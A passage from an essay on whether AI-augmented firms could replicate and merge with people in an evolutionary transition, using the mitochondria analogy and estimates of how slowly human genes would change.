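Companies may be more likely than families to become combined human-machine units. They vary and compete, but they seldom reproduce, because training people and transferring a whole organisation is expensive. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm's AI systems stored its routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could copy these to a new site and hire people to work with them. The new firm would resemble the old one, and the versions that copied themselves most reliably would become more common. Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, arguing that such businesses could bring about a transition that nobody intended. His analysis is theoretical and the results are preliminary.

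Whether a human-machine unit could evolve depends largely on who controls its copies. A chain that opens a hundred branches and updates all their software from headquarters has grown but hasn't reproduced in the evolutionary sense, because any difference between branches lasts only until the next update. Selection could act on the branches if they were independent, kept what they learned and founded new branches.

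A new firm of this kind would hire strangers rather than inherit its workers as a cell inherits its mitochondria, so the workers' genes would not be passed down with the software. If its working hours left staff childless, this would not harm the firm as long as it could recruit replacements. The workers would be less like mitochondria than like the raw ingredients in Spiegelman's test tube, which the RNA used to make more of itself. Rainey expects these firms to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, but this would have little effect on human genes unless compliant people also had more children.

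The commercial route therefore gives genes the least protection. It needs human labour, at least for a time, but it doesn't tie the firm's reproduction to anyone's family.

### What would be left of human genes

Blackmore compared people to mitochondria several years before Rainey did, wondering in 2014 whether machines might absorb human thinkers "to provide the energy" while we went about our lives and the important thinking happened beyond our understanding. In 2015 Blackmore noted that both partners had gained from the merger that produced mitochondria, because each could concentrate on what it did best.

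People would be a very poor source of energy in the literal sense. Someone who pedals a generator at 75 watts for eight hours produces 0.6 kilowatt-hours, worth about six cents at ten cents a unit, and eats food that costs far more. People instead contribute the work of running the power stations, which machines might one day do more cheaply themselves. Even mitochondria can be dispensable, since the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* has lost its own completely.

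Mitochondria descend from a bacterium and now live in nearly every kind of animal and plant cell, so the bacterium's lineage is far more numerous than it could have been alone. But it has lost most of its influence over what evolves next. Human genes could end up in a similar position if people and AI reproduced together. Rainey warns that people would have no advantage from having created AI, because selection on the combination would not depend on which part came first. Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute quotes him as saying that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced "more complex and stable forms of organisation". That is true of the cell as a whole, but it is less reassuring if humans would be the part that loses autonomy, as mitochondria did.

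Human genes would change slowly in most versions of this future. Suppose AI makes some human ability unnecessary, and a gene variant that weakens the ability gives its carriers a 1 per cent advantage per generation, perhaps because they need less food. For the variant to spread from 1 per cent of the gene pool to half would take about

ln(99) / ln(1.01) ≈ 460 generations,

or nearly 13,000 years. The AI could go through thousands of versions in that time, so almost all the evolution of the combined unit would happen in its artificial part.

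Institutions could speed up the human side. Rainey mentions a borderline case where people can have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. If a variant that suited the system gave its carriers a 50 per cent advantage, the same change would take about 11 generations, or a little over 300 years. This would require extraordinary control over people's lives. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper doesn't predict a merger, which is a more cautious position than he took in 2023.

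Some of the bacterium's genes survived by moving to the nucleus. Human genes could do something similar only as data. A machine could store a person's DNA sequence and copy it indefinitely, and if a replicator is information, the genes would in a sense still exist. But the number of copies would then depend on what the machines used the sequence for, rather than on whether it helped build people who had children.
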